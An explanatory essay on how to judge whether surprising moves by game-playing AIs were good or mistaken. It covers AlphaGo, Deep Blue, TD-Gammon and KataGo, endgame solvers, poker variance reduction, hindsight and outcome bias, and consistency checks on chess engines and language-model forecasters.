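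Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, posted on Twitter that AlphaGo had gone wrong at move 79 but hadn't realised it until move 87. WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) gives his clarification that by "realisation" he meant only the output of the value network, which "was around 70% at move 79 and then dived on move 87". AlphaGo, playing Black, made the odd-numbered moves, so it had played four moves, from 79 to 85, before its win estimate fell. Anyone relying on that estimate would have had no warning at the moment of the error.

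After move 87 AlphaGo played several poor moves, one of them so bad that Irpan, who had played only about ten games of Go, could see it was awful. He thought such moves came from the way this kind of search behaves in a losing position. If every sound move leads to a likely defeat, a wild move can score better because it wins whenever the opponent answers badly. A strong human opponent answers correctly, the position gets worse, and the next wild move looks even better by comparison. Irpan had seen the same thing in a small program for noughts and crosses. When the opponent threatened to complete either of two lines, the program blocked neither and built up a line of its own, because its only chance was to get another turn.

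Irpan trusted this explanation more than any other, but he doubted that anyone could get beyond reasonable theories, because so many network outputs go into a single move. The problem was more urgent for the experts in the room. At the press conference, a journalist observed that the experts had seen moves that made no sense to them but had hesitated to call them mistakes, and asked what would happen if a medical system behaved this way. Hassabis replied that AlphaGo was a prototype and that healthcare would require stringent testing.

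The hesitation was reasonable, because experts had criticised AlphaGo's moves in the previous three games and AlphaGo had won all three. To someone who saw only a stone on a pointless spot, the point-losing moves of game 2 and the collapse in game 4 could look alike. The difference was whether AlphaGo was ahead, and the audience couldn't see its win estimate.

Opinion of move 78 changed within a day. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that by the Monday after the game, Redmond had reviewed the position carefully and was convinced that the move didn't work. It had still prompted AlphaGo's fatal error, which DeepMind's team was trying to understand. In June 2016 Aja Huang, a member of that team, told an audience in the Netherlands that the team had fixed the weakness and that the program would now answer move 78 in a way that kept Black's advantage.

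Amateurs later tested the position with Leela Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaGo's successors. One ran about 5 million playouts on the position before move 78. Leela Zero put Black's chance of winning at more than 80% and never examined Lee's move. When he played the move himself, Leela Zero answered as AlphaGo had and followed the game until move 83, where it chose a different move. From there he had two copies play each other with 2 million playouts a move, and Black won.

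That result is weaker evidence that move 78 failed than it seems, because Leela Zero also missed the correct reply, which was to threaten the wedging stone with capture from below. Other engines have found this reply, and a strong amateur who discussed the test thought that players of his level could find it given some time. Since both sides in the test missed the reply, as AlphaGo had, the test can't show what happens after the correct move 79. But if Black could still win from move 83, then the move 79 that AlphaGo played may not have lost the game by itself, and its later moves contributed to the loss.

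Most likely, Lee was losing before move 78 and would still have been losing after it if AlphaGo had answered correctly. In a lost position every move loses against perfect play, so perfect play gives no reason to prefer one to another. Move 78 stood out because it was hard for AlphaGo to answer, and against that opponent it was the best move of the match. Kyunghyang Shinmun reported in 2026 that people still call it a divine move. The phrase is fair as a description of the problem Lee set, but misleading if it means that the move was sound.

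### Deep Blue's last move in game 1

Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, reportedly benefited from a mistake. On 3 May 1997 it played the first game of its rematch against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. On move 44 it moved a rook to the far side of the board, where the rook did nothing to stop Kasparov's advancing pawns. Kasparov pushed one of them and won the game.

Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, said on a programme carried by UALR Public Radio (2014) that any chess expert could see Deep Blue was going to lose in the long run. He said it was calculating a move that would prolong the game as much as possible, then switched at the last second to a completely different one.

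The story became famous through Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise*, for which he interviewed Campbell. According to Finley's account, taken from the book, the machine couldn't select a move and picked one at random. Silver argued that Kasparov, unable to explain the move, concluded that "the counterintuitive play must be a sign of superior intelligence" (quoted by Boyd). If Silver is right, Kasparov reached the conclusion that the argument for deference supports, and it was wrong.

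The move had no effect on the first game, which was already lost. Its supposed effect came in the second, which Deep Blue won. Kasparov, visibly upset, got up and walked away from the board. Deep Blue won two of the five games after the first and drew the other three.

In Campbell's own account, Deep Blue had a sensible move and dropped it, but in the book's version it couldn't find a move at all. Finley's article also links the bug to grandmaster Yasser Seirawan's praise for "an incredibly refined move, of defending while ahead", though Deep Blue wasn't ahead at the end of game 1. The remark fits a move from game 2 much better, and TIME places the glitch in that game. Retellings seem to have merged a meaningless move from a game Deep Blue lost with an admired move from a game it won.

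The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* says that IBM's team had fixed the bug before the second game, so it can't explain the play that impressed people in that game. The article treats the idea that the bug decided the match as speculation. Boyd thinks the move clearly affected Kasparov but nobody will ever fully know how. Kasparov had other reasons to be unsettled, above all the way he lost game 2.

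IBM released Deep Blue's detailed logs only after dismantling the machine. According to The Conversation, later analysis of the logs showed that Deep Blue had made several big mistakes in the match. Kasparov didn't have the logs while he was playing, and the one odd move he had to interpret was consistent with both a fault and a depth of calculation he couldn't follow.

Strictly, the rook move wasn't a blunder, because the position was lost whatever Deep Blue played. It was a poor practical choice, since it gave up the small chance that a longer game would have offered. But if Silver is right about Kasparov's state of mind, the move helped Deep Blue more than a stubborn defence would have.

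### TD-Gammon's openings

In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon mainly by playing against itself. It played several opening rolls differently from experts, and it was possible to measure whether its choices were right.

One of these was a 4 and a 1. Experts generally used the 4 to bring down a checker from the middle of the board and the 1 to "slot" their five-point, which means leaving a single checker exposed on a valuable point in the hope of covering it on the next turn. The opponent hits that checker with 15 of the 36 possible rolls, and a hit sets the player back, but players had long considered the risk worth taking. TD-Gammon instead used the 1 to separate its two rearmost checkers.

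No single game could show who was right, because the dice and later decisions affect the result far more than an opening move does. Suppose one play wins 51% of the time and the other 50%. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence takes about 20,000 games with each, which reduces the random error in the difference to about half a percentage point. One player couldn't settle the matter in a lifetime of tournaments, especially for a roll that comes up in only a few openings out of a hundred.

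In a rollout, a program plays the same position to the end thousands of times with fresh dice and averages the results. Rollouts favoured TD-Gammon's play with this roll, and tournament players largely gave up the slot. This evidence is imperfect because the program plays both sides and may handle the positions after one opening better than those after the other. But it is based on many continuations of the move rather than a single game.

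TD-Gammon's openings are much less famous than move 37 or move 78. No opponent's confidence collapsed because of them, and no single evening drew a large audience to them. Of the six cases, though, the later verdict on these openings rests on the most games.

### KataGo against Shin Jinseo

The most recent case comes from Shin Jinseo's three games against KataGo in Seoul in July 2026, which marked the tenth anniversary of Lee Sedol's match. The match computer estimated that Shin's two-stone head start was worth about 18.5 points and that his chance of winning was 99%, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. Shin had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move.

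With its second stone of the first game, KataGo approached Shin's corner from three spaces away. A person would normally have come closer or extended along the side. In Segye Ilbo's *신진서, 인공지능과 접바둑서 흑 불계패*, Hong Min-pyo, the Korean national team coach, who was commentating on television, calls it a move he had never seen in his life. Morse, who knew the handicap mode was off, told Lantz that the choice was "astoundingly unlikely" for KataGo. The move was possible because the program decides which moves to examine with a small degree of randomness, but he thought something very unusual had happened.

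According to Son, Shin told reporters after the game, "That move alone may have been about a one-point mistake." But he said the move had made his whole month of preparation useless. He had planned to avoid fighting and protect his lead, and he said he never managed to play the game he wanted.

Shin's lead lasted into the middle game. Segye Ilbo puts his first serious mistake at move 90, after which the game was close, and the decisive one at move 102, when he tried and failed to surround a large group of white stones. The estimate then put KataGo ahead for the first time. Shin resigned after 245 moves, about 28.8 points behind.

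Between the start of the game and the resignation, the estimated score moved by about 47 points in KataGo's favour, from 18.5 behind to 28.8 ahead. Shin estimated that the strange approach move lost KataGo one point, so later moves had to make up that point as well. Any benefit from the move must therefore have come through its effect on Shin, who, as the first section described, took it as a sign that KataGo was trying to exploit him. His account is the best evidence for this effect, but he gave it after losing. If he had won, the same move might have been remembered as a harmless oddity that lost KataGo a point.

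Shin won the second game, two days later, by 4.5 points. He steered it into a long opening sequence that he knew by heart. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that he followed it for more than 50 moves without error, settling a quarter of the board before KataGo could complicate it. Later he chose to cut a large white group in two, which was the kind of fight he had promised to avoid, and this time it worked. His estimated chance of winning fell to 89% at one point. He won the third game by 11.5 points, and his estimated chance of winning never dropped below 95%.

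The 99% figure, like the one in 10,000, needs careful reading. It estimates how often Black would win from the starting position if both sides played at about the engine's own level. According to Morse, professionals who take the same two-stone start against FineArt, another strong Go engine, lose about 90% of their games. Those games are casual, played at a minute a move, and Shin is stronger than most of these professionals and had far more time. Even so, the gap between 99% and roughly 10% is too large to treat the first figure as a forecast for a human player. Nor does the defeat in game 1 mean that Shin threw away a certain win, since many experts had said before the match that a single victory for him would be a success.

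Three games are too few to estimate Shin's true winning rate precisely. Two wins out of three are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a rate anywhere between about 9% and 99%. Shin told The Korea Times that he still couldn't say with confidence that he would consistently beat KataGo with two stones.

He also said that KataGo's weakness seemed to be that it was too perfect, because it doesn't take desperate risks even when behind. In 2016 people had complained of the opposite, when AlphaGo fell behind in game 4 and made absurd gambles. Part of the difference is probably that KataGo's evaluation includes the score, so sound moves still have value in a lost game. Morse expects the organisers to turn on the handicap mode for a future match, and KataGo would then play more moves like those that upset Shin in game 1, this time by design.

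### What single cases can show

One well-checked case is enough to refute a general rule. Move 37, played in March 2016, shows that a move no professional would consider is not always an error. The 70% win estimate at move 79 shows that a very strong engine's estimate does not always fall as soon as it makes a serious mistake. Neither case shows how often such things happen, which a judge needs to know when deciding about the next surprising move.

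Famous cases are a poor guide to how often surprising moves are good, because people don't choose them at random. Suppose an engine plays 100 surprising moves, each in a different game, and 90 are good and 10 are blunders. It wins 95% of the games with a good move and 60% of those with a blunder. On average, the wins contain 85.5 good moves and 6 blunders, and the defeats contain 4.5 good moves and 4 blunders.

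If writers retell every surprising move from a defeat but only one in 20 from a win, they will retell about 13 moves. About a third of those will be blunders, although the true share is a tenth. If they retell only the moves from wins, the share falls to 6.6%, and readers will hear about six blunders that look brilliant. The engine plays the same in both cases. More than half of the surprising moves in the defeats were good, but people would still suspect them first.

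Lee's wedge, Deep Blue's rook move and KataGo's approach all came from the side that was probably already losing. A losing player risks little with an unsound move, since the position's true value can't fall any further. Most such attempts fail and are forgotten. The famous ones are those where the opponent made a mistake afterwards, so they make surprise look much more effective than it is.

A move's fame also depends on how good a story it makes. Go engines have since introduced opening moves that changed professional play more than move 37 did, but few people outside the game could name one. Those moves spread gradually through study, whereas move 37 left a champion thinking on camera for 15 minutes about how to answer it.

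Game 5, the last of Lee's match, contains a surprising move that never became famous. Early in the game, AlphaGo seemed to misplay a fight in the bottom right corner. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* calls the move a clear mistake, though Redmond thought it had probably lost only about five points. Soon after AlphaGo had won, Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* that what was apparently the same move looked like a mistake but "could have been a creative and effective new move". By one count, AlphaGo was about 2.5 points ahead when Lee resigned. If it had lost another three points anywhere on the board, Lee would have won, and few people would have wondered whether the move was creative.

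## How reliable judgement in hindsight is

We can still only estimate whether AlphaGo's corner move in game 5 was a mistake, because nobody can compute the true value of a Go position with most of the board open. Near the end of a game, a judge can sometimes compare an engine's move with the true value, because programs have solved every chess position with up to seven pieces and certain Go endgames. Everywhere else, judges rely on longer search, averages over many games, or people who already know how things turned out.

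### Exact solutions in chess

An endgame table lists every legal position with a particular set of pieces, along with its result under perfect play. A program builds the table backwards from checkmate. It first marks every checkmate as a loss for the player to move. It then marks a position as a win if any move leads to a loss for the opponent, and as a loss if every move leads to a win for the opponent. The program repeats this step until it finds no new wins or losses, and the remaining positions are draws.

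Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used such tables to check Leela Chess Zero. They counted only strict blunders, moves that turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. With three pieces on the board and 400 playouts per move, the engine made none, and with four pieces it made a few among 20.6 million positions. Haque (2021) added a random sample of 830,716 positions from a harder ending (king, queen and rook against king and queen).

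| Playouts per move | Mistakes per million, four pieces | Mistakes per million, five pieces |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 2,306 | 18,573 |
| 400 | 35 | 857 |
| 800 | 12 | 516 |
| 1,600 | 4 | 278 |

These rates probably overstate how often the engine blunders in such endings in a serious game, where it would run far more than 1,600 playouts. They also weight every legal position equally, including many that no sensible game would reach. On the other hand, five pieces is very few, and nobody can extend the table to a middlegame with 25. Adding one piece multiplied the error rate at 1,600 playouts by about 65, although part of that increase comes from Haque's choice of a difficult ending.

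In one of the engine's rare mistakes, White has a pawn one step from promotion and Black's rook is giving check. The king moves Kd3 and Kd5 both win, while Kc3 only draws. Before any search, the network rated Kc3 at 0.91 on a scale where 1 is a certain win, against 0.85 for Kd3 and 0.39 for Kd5. Kc3 kept the highest average value for 6,000 playouts, and the engine needed about 12,000 before it chose a winning move. Someone who used the same engine at 1,600 playouts to review a human game would have marked a player down for the winning move Kd3 and approved of Kc3.

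More search doesn't always make an engine's verdict more accurate. In a five-piece position that Haque describes, the engine ranked a winning move first for 36 playouts, then ranked drawing moves first until playout 80,187. An analyst who began at 40 playouts and doubled the search ten times, to 40,960, would have seen a drawing move ranked first every time and might have taken that as confirmation. The only sign of a problem was that the engine switched from one drawing move to another during that span.

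Engines of different design also make different mistakes. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, compared the two engines' networks without search. Stockfish erred in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. Some of Stockfish's errors clustered where a human player would expect none. With a queen and rook against a lone pawn, it was about five times as likely to spoil a win when White was attacking the pawn as when the pawn was safe. Search removes many of these errors, but because errors can cluster, an overall error rate can be a poor guide to the error rate in a particular kind of position.

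### Exact solutions in Go

Go has no equivalent of chess's endgame tables, because it doesn't get simpler the way chess does as pieces leave the board. But late in some Go games, stones that can't be captured divide the remaining area into small, separate regions. A solver can work out all the play within each region, assign each a mathematical value, and combine the values to find the best move on the whole board.

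Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, used a solver of this kind to test KataGo on 22 problems by the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each, White moves first and can win by half a point with perfect play. The problems are hard for people too. Husna (2024), in *Analyzing KataGo*, recounts that Berlekamp once beat a Japanese champion from a prepared endgame, then swapped sides and beat the same player again.

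KataGo's strong network chose a winning move in 58% of the problems without search and in 74% with 100 playouts, averaged over five runs. It chose a winning move 98% of the time on 126 positions from games the solver had played against itself. Those positions usually offer several winning moves, and they get easier toward the end of the game. But a 2% error rate adds up over a game. When KataGo played the winning side against the solver from 120 such positions, it won 109. The solver won all 120 when it had the winning side.

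Giving the engine more time helped less than might be expected. Husna and Müller doubled the search ten times, up to 102,400 playouts, and found that the strong network's success rate rose at first, then began to fall. In one problem it chose a winning move after about 1,600 playouts but changed to a losing one after searching further. In another, it hadn't found the only winning move after 200,000 playouts and kept switching among three losing moves. Haque, Husna and colleagues report in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* that its win estimate there stayed at about 30–34%, although White had a forced win.

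Husna and Müller trace many of the errors to long corridors of nearly equal value, where KataGo tended to choose a simple capture worth slightly less. These are composed problems decided by half a point, so they are weak evidence of how often KataGo errs in ordinary games. They show that a superhuman engine can be wrong about a position that can be solved mathematically, and that longer analysis by the same engine may not reveal the error.

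Even when a position has been solved exactly, whether a move is an error depends on what counts as a good move. In 125 of the positions from perfect games, KataGo with a small search preserved the win or loss 97.6% of the time, but it found the move with the largest local gain only 85% of the time. A reviewer would count three errors by the first standard and 19 by the second.

A reputation for perfect play is unreliable in other games as well. When researchers solved awari, an African board game, they checked two leading programs that people had assumed were almost perfect. Husna and Müller report that the programs had chosen correct moves only 82% and 87% of the time.

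Outside these solved positions, there is indirect proof that engines make mistakes. Müller pointed out in a talk on this work that when a strong Go program plays itself, Black wins some games and White wins others. Perfect play from the same start would always give the same result, so some of the games must contain a blunder, even if nobody can say which move it was.

### Longer search by a strong engine

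When no exact solution exists, the usual way to judge a move is to let a strong engine examine the position for much longer than it had during the game. The best record of how often this longer analysis changes the verdict comes from Go on small boards. KataGo's developer has published large opening books for these boards, each a tree of positions with KataGo's estimates, and has kept earlier versions for comparison.

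KataGo's opening books give the engine extra time and also, according to the website that hosts them, force it to examine moves it would normally dismiss after a brief look. The program picks a position, runs a full search and adds the preferred move to the tree. It then bans that move and searches again, spending thousands of playouts on the alternatives. For the 7×7 board, a full search took about 15,000 playouts, and the program repeated the cycle many thousands of times.

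On 7×7, the method corrected many of KataGo's live errors but hardly changed the main lines. KataGo's *7x7 Highlights and Discoveries* (2021) gives an example that depends on a seki, a standoff in which neither side can capture the other without losing its own stones. KataGo's live analysis got the line wrong, and the expanded book corrected it. The human record changed more. For decades, published solutions had Black winning by nine points under Japanese rules. In 2020, analysts using KataGo found that a probing cut lets White save a point, so the margin is probably eight. A research team had published the key moves in 2011 but hadn't drawn that conclusion, and later analysts seem not to have known about the work.

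Larger boards produced larger reversals. On 8×8, some lines that looked like draws after millions of playouts turned out to be losses, and a few moves that had looked losing turned out to be as good as any. On 9×9, KataGo had rated a common first move, the 3-4 point (three lines from one edge and four from another), as probably optimal but difficult to play. The book published in 2023 contradicted that rating. *KataGo 9x9 opening book is up now!* reports that the move is now likely to be slightly inferior, and adds that deeper analysis might contradict this too.

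*Wacky 9x9 book refinements* traces one reversed verdict to a missed move deep in the search tree. An existing book rated White's eighth move in a well-known opening as bad and possibly losing, while the new version rated it as probably fine. The difference came from a later move, a "clamp" on the second line. The network had given the clamp a 19% probability, so the search for the old book spent thousands of playouts on it. But that search predicted that Black would capture a stone in reply, and it missed White's answer, which was to abandon the stone and jump further in.

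The February 2026 update to KataGo's 9x9 opening books was about 70% larger than the previous version. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most openings rated as draws kept that rating, though some deep positions changed from winning to losing. The developer knew of no major opening line that had been a confident draw and was now refuted. One move that had looked suspect became a possible draw.

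This record supports moderate confidence in judgement in hindsight. A verdict that still holds after several rounds of forced exploration is much better evidence than one from a single long search, because the later rounds cover options the first one neglected. But all the versions use closely related networks, so they may share errors, as AlphaGo and KataGo may about move 37.

### Ranking strong players with a weaker engine

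Sometimes the only available judge is weaker than the player. Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko used such a judge in *Computer Analysis of World Chess Champions* (2006). They had the chess engine Crafty analyse games from world championship matches and recorded how much worse it rated each champion's move than its own choice. They left out opening moves and positions that were already decided, then averaged the differences for each player. José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, had the lowest average, about a tenth of a pawn per move.

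Crafty searched 12 half-moves ahead and was weaker than some of the players it graded, so if a champion saw further, Crafty would have recorded the better move as a mistake. Guid and Bratko argue that players can still be ranked, because a ranking needs only their average losses. Suppose player A really loses 0.10 pawns per move and player B loses 0.15. If Crafty's errors add 0.05 to both, the figures become 0.15 and 0.20, and A still ranks first. Random errors matter less as the number of moves grows. If the recorded loss varies by 0.3 pawns from move to move, the average over 1,000 moves is accurate to about 0.01, which is enough to separate the two players.

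The argument fails if the engine's errors favour one player. Suppose A often plays deep moves that Crafty misjudges, so that its errors add 0.08 pawns to A's average loss but only 0.01 to B's. The recorded figures are then 0.18 for A and 0.16 for B, which ranks B first even though A is the stronger player. Style creates a similar problem. Capablanca liked simple positions, where there are fewer chances to go wrong and an engine's evaluations are more reliable, whereas Mikhail Tal sought complications. Guid and Bratko tried to measure the complexity of positions by how much the engine's choice of move changed as it searched deeper.

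In later work they repeated the analysis at other search depths and with stronger engines, and the order of the players stayed largely the same. This answers the objection that the ranking depended on Crafty's settings, but it doesn't fully answer the objection about style, which could affect all the engines alike. Even a perfect ranking of the players wouldn't make Crafty reliable on a single surprising move, because its errors are most likely on moves whose consequences lie beyond its search depth.

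### Repeated play when luck is involved

In poker, a player can make the right decision and lose a large sum to an unlikely card. Judging players by their results therefore takes a great many hands. In 2015, the program Claudico played 80,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four professionals over seven days. It lost by more than nine big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand). Professionals consider that a huge margin, but *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes the result as only on the edge of statistical significance.

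The average loss was about 0.09 big blinds per hand. If the total was about two standard errors from zero, the standard deviation of a single hand's result was about 13 big blinds, or roughly 140 times the average loss, so one hand is almost no evidence of who is better. The number of hands needed grows with the square of that ratio, so a difference half as large would have taken about 320,000 hands to detect with the same confidence.

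Later matches were also long. Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands against four professionals in 2017 and won by about 15 big blinds per 100 hands. Another program, DeepStack, played about 45,000 hands against 33 players.

AIVAT reduces the number by removing some of the luck from each result. Take a player who receives a good card half the time and then wins an average of 3 chips, and otherwise receives a bad card and loses 1. The player's true average is a gain of 1 chip. Now suppose an imperfect program values the good card at 1 and the bad card at −2, an average of −0.5. AIVAT adds the program's average value before the deal and subtracts its value after it:

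corrected result = actual result + value before the deal − value after the deal

This gives 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 with the good card and −1 − 0.5 + 2 = 0.5 with the bad card. The average is still 1, but the gap between the two results has shrunk from 4 chips to 1. The program's wrong valuations didn't bias the answer, because the corrections average zero whatever values it uses, and better valuations would only remove more of the noise.

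Earlier methods already corrected for the cards in this way. AIVAT, developed by Burch and colleagues, also corrects for the player's own random choices. Good poker players vary their play so that opponents can't read them, and a bluff that comes at the right moment is partly luck. If the program's strategy is on record, the probability of each choice is known, and AIVAT can correct for the choice as it does for the cards. It can also average over the other hands the program might have held with the same betting, since the opponent couldn't tell those hands apart.

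Together these steps cut the number of hands needed by more than a factor of ten, so a match like Claudico's would need fewer than 8,000 hands instead of 80,000. DeepStack's developers reported a larger gain from the same method, AIVAT. DeepStack's win was a little over four standard errors from zero on the raw results and more than 20 with AIVAT.

The method has two limits as a way of judging decisions. It needs the exact probabilities of the chance events and of at least one player's choices, which a program can supply but a person can't. It also estimates how well a player does on average, so a corrected loss on a single hand is still noisy and doesn't show that any particular bet was wrong.

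### How people judge after the event

When no engine can determine whether a decision was good, people usually review it knowing the outcome, which changes their judgement in two ways. Hindsight bias makes the outcome seem more predictable than it was. Outcome bias makes a decision seem better or worse because of how it turned out, even if everyone agrees on what the chances were.

Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975). In one experiment, participants read about a little-known war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes. People who weren't told the result gave a British victory a probability of about a third, while people who were told that the British had won gave it more than half. Groups who were told of a different result also gave that result a higher probability.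 In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have done without knowing the result. They still gave the reported result a higher probability than people who hadn't been told it.

Someone reviewing a surprising decision that failed may honestly believe that anyone could have seen the failure coming. Asking the reviewer to ignore the outcome isn't enough to correct this.

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey separated outcome bias from hindsight bias by telling readers the odds. In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition. A bypass operation would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decides to operate. In one version the operation succeeds, and in another the man dies. On these figures, operating adds an average of 3.8 years of life, since 92% of patients gain five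 years and 8% lose ten. Because readers already know the odds, the outcome gives them no further evidence about whether the choice was sound.

Participants rated a medical decision more favourably when the patient lived. Across five studies of medical decisions and gambles, people who knew the outcome was good rated the thinking as better or the decision-maker as more competent, or were more willing to let that person decide for them. Those who were asked said that outcomes shouldn't count. With the gambles, ratings also rose when the option the person had rejected turned out badly.

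Most of those participants were students judging short descriptions, so experts might do better. Robert Caplan and colleagues tested this in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991). They took 21 real cases in which a patient had been harmed under anaesthesia and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 practising anaesthetists whether the care had been appropriate. Each reviewer saw only one version of a case and didn't know the purpose of the study.

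The severity of the injury significantly affected the ratings in 15 of the 21 pairs, even though the doctors knew the field well and were judging the same care in both cases of each pair. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one reduced the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28.

One could defend the reviewers by arguing that outcomes are evidence, because bad care causes more serious injuries and a severe injury may hint at details the case summary leaves out. Suppose a reviewer starts out 70% confident that the care was appropriate and falls by 31 points, to 39%. By Bayes' rule, a permanent injury would have to count between three and four times as heavily against the care as a temporary one to justify that drop. That could be reasonable for a few kinds of error, but it is a lot to infer from severity alone when the summary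 already describes what the doctor did. The defence is weaker still in Baron and Hershey's case, because the description gives the risks.

The practical remedy is to hide the outcome from the reviewer, much as an engine re-analyses a position without using the game's result. This works best if someone kept a record at the time of what was known, because a file assembled after a failure tends to contain the details that now look important. A reviewer may also be able to guess the outcome from the fact that there is a review.

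### What games supply

Even when the outcome is hidden, a reviewer outside games lacks three things that make it possible to re-analyse a game with an engine. The first is a fixed goal. KataGo's analysis of 7×7 Go includes a position where one move keeps a draw under Japanese rules but loses under Chinese rules, because the two systems count certain points differently. The players agree on the rules beforehand, so there is no dispute about which result applies. People reviewing a medical or business decision may discover only afterwards that they disagree about what it was meant to achieve.

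In a game, an engine can also return to the position before a surprising move, play the ordinary move instead and continue to the end, as many times as computing resources allow. A doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, so researchers have to use records of other patients to estimate what another treatment would have done. Those patients may differ in ways the records don't show.

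Finally, a game ends at a point set by its rules. The consequences of a move can still be hard to trace. In *Updates and a New Run*, Jane Street, the trading firm where KataGo's developer has worked, describes a classic Go problem whose early choices can take effect as much as 100 moves later, and which remained unsolved after person-years of study. But the players at least know which final position they are trying to reach. Baron and Hershey's bypass operation has no such endpoint. After one month, reviewers would find that the operation had killed 8% of patients and that almost everyone who had declined it was still alive. After 15 years, they would find that the patients who had the operation had done better overall.

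## Finding errors without waiting for the outcome

A judge can find some of a system's errors without knowing the true value of any position or waiting for the outcome. One way is to ask the system several related questions and check whether its answers can all be true together. Another is to train an opponent specifically to beat that system and see where the system loses.

### Answers that can't all be true

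Suppose a system gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. Nobody has to wait for the tournament to know that something is wrong, because a team can't win the cup without surviving the group stage. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this kind of reasoning into a general test. A system f passes a check if, for all questions x₁, x₂ and so on,

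P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

P is a relation between the questions, and a person can verify it. Q is a relation that the true answers must satisfy whenever P holds. In the example, P is the fact that winning the cup requires surviving the group stage. Q is the rule that the chance of surviving can't be lower than the chance of winning.

The true answers always satisfy Q, so if the system's answers violate it, at least one of them must be wrong. The check can't show which one, because either raising the 40% answer to 50% or lowering the 50% answer to 40% would remove the violation.

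When two answers should be equal, comparing them also gives a minimum size for the error. If an engine rates a position at 20% and the same position, turned around, at 60%, at least one estimate is off by 20 points or more, whatever the correct figure is.

Fluri and colleagues mainly used rules that hold without exception, so every violation is a real error. Looser rules would catch more errors, but a person would have to separate the real errors from false alarms.

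### Four checks on a chess engine

The team applied four checks to Leela Chess Zero, using 400 playouts per position, which is enough for superhuman play.

The forced-move check uses positions with only one legal move. Playing that move can't change the result, so the evaluation should stay the same. In the recommended-move check, the researchers played the engine's first choice. The evaluation should hardly change, since it already assumes that both sides will play their best moves. For position mirroring, they swapped White's and Black's set-ups, so the player whose turn it is faces the same problem. Board transformations rotate or reflect the board, which makes no difference if there are no pawns and nobody can castle.

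The first three checks used 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. The board-transformation check needed positions without pawns, which are rare in such games, so it used 200,000 randomly generated positions with the same four pieces on each side. Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so a gap of 0.5 is half the difference between a draw and a win.

| Check | Positions | Gap over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
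|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% |

Board transformations have the highest rates partly because the researchers applied seven rotations or reflections to each position and recorded the largest gap, whereas mirroring gives only one comparison.

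In a position from one master game, Leela recommended moving a rook to e8 and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After the move, that estimate fell to 0%, so at least one of the two estimates was off by 34 points or more. A beginner could see this from the numbers alone, but it takes some chess analysis to see that the rook move was a blunder that gave White a chance to checkmate, and that the second estimate was therefore closer to the truth.

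More search reduced failures, but slowly. When Fluri and colleagues increased the search eightfold, to 3,200 playouts, failures fell by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. Failures plotted against search on logarithmic scales formed almost a straight line. If that trend continued, cutting failures a hundredfold would take roughly 160 to 6,000 times as much search.

Most random positions pass the checks, so random testing is inefficient. For board transformations, the researchers tried a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters positions and favours those that produce the largest gaps. With Leela at 1,600 playouts, the share of positions with a gap over 0.75 rose from 0.01% to 0.09%, and two repeat runs gave 0.2% and 0.08%. The share with a gap over 0.05 fell from 15% to about 9%, so the gain was in finding severe errors. These higher rates don't measure how often the engine errs in play, because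 the algorithm selects for positions with large gaps.

Stockfish also failed some cases of every check. Its evaluations don't convert cleanly to Leela's scale, so the results can't show which engine is more consistent.

### Forecasts by language models

Consistency checks are especially useful for forecasts of distant events, because nobody can grade those forecasts for years. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the probability of an event and, separately, of its opposite. In 10.9% of 175 pairs, the two probabilities added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. Rewording a question changed the forecast by more than 20 points in 12.5% of 104 cases, and random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of those failures.

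A similar problem appeared in legal decisions. In 78 of 1,560 cases, GPT-3.5-turbo refused a suspect bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to ten checks and measured each violation by the profit it would guarantee someone trading against the forecaster. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election and will trade at those prices. Someone can sell it a $1 ticket on each party for 60 cents, collecting $1.20. Only one party can win, so the seller pays out at most $1 and keeps at least 20 cents.

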